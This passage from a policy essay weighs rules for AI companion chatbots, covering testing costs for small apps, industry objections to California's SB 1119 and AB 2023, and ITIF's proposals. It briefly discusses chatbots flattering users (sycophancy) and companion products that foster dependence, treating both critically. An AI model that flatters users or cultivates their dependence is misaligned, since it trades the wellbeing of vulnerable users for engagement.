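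The best argument against treating every companion as entertainment is that some Replika users credited it with saving their lives. Techdirt points out that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek professional help, so delaying a chatbot could leave some people with no help at all. A regulator could shorten the wait for products with good early evidence of benefit, such as results from a small trial like Woebot's. It could also let people in crisis use an unapproved chatbot under a clinician's supervision, as the FDA allows with some experimental medicines.

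### Small companies and industry objections

Testing costs nearly the same however many customers a company has, so an app with 100,000 users would pay $41 to $92 per user, a hundred times as much as the illustrative product. American Action Forum's *AI Companions* cites data showing that 337 companion apps worldwide had revenue in 2025 and that the sector's mobile revenue that year was about $120 million. That is an average of roughly $356,000 an app, far less than the cost of the trial alone. Applying the rule to every company would close most of them and leave the market to the largest.

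A law could require only the simulation for products with fewer than 100,000 users and add the other stages as they grow. Small apps could still harm their users. A company might also split its product to stay below the threshold, so the regulator would need to count the users of related apps together. Developers using the same underlying model could also share a trial if their products were similar enough.

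Large companies have their own reasons for supporting or opposing particular rules. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote to California's governor in support of SB 1119, including its requirements to address risks before release and undergo independent audits. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to write state rules that exempted some of their key products. OpenAI's support suggests that at least one large developer considers assessments and audits workable, but it does not show that a start-up could afford them.

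The CalChamber coalition opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but supported giving children access to AI with assessments and parental controls. In a June letter about a twin bill, AB 2023, CalChamber (2026) objected that "severe" psychological harm had no objective benchmark to separate it from ordinary disappointment or loneliness. It asked how a company could supply data from actual use before a product had any users. It also warned that almost any risk can look foreseeable after a tragedy, and that publishing detailed assessments would discourage companies from writing candid ones.

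The objection about definitions is the strongest of these, and naming a questionnaire and a margin in advance would largely answer it. A trial would also provide data from actual use before general release. To limit judgment in hindsight, a law could give some protection in court to a developer that passed, provided it had reported everything it knew. The coalition also wanted new assessments only after a material change, and the final version of SB 1119 mostly follows this.

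TechNet, another trade group, objected that California had passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 and had no evidence yet of whether it worked. It also argued that requiring a risk assessment is inconsistent with fixing the same time limits for every product, including a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. The second objection is a reasonable criticism of the time limits, but it also supports testing, because good results could justify relaxing the limits for a particular product.

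*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published in August 2026 by the American technology think tank ITIF, accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for effective regulation. It favours parental controls, protocols for suicidal users, more research and shared industry standards. It opposes bans on minors' use, time limits and broad duties to prevent "harm", because companies afraid of lawsuits might also block helpful conversations about suicide or eating disorders. It also rejects rules against sycophancy, partly because the term is vague and partly because users prefer flattering models, though the earlier experiments on flattery showed that this preference is weak evidence of benefit.

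ITIF nevertheless praises Utah's provision for testing mental-health chatbots by comparing their risk with that of ordinary therapy. It also suggests that chatbots proven to meet the necessary standards should face fewer restrictions on discussing suicide with children than chatbots not designed for it. Developers would then have a commercial reason to test, and untested general assistants could still be released. The approach would do less about companion chatbots whose makers promise only company, because those makers could accept the restriction on discussing suicide and still release products that foster dependence, without testing for it.
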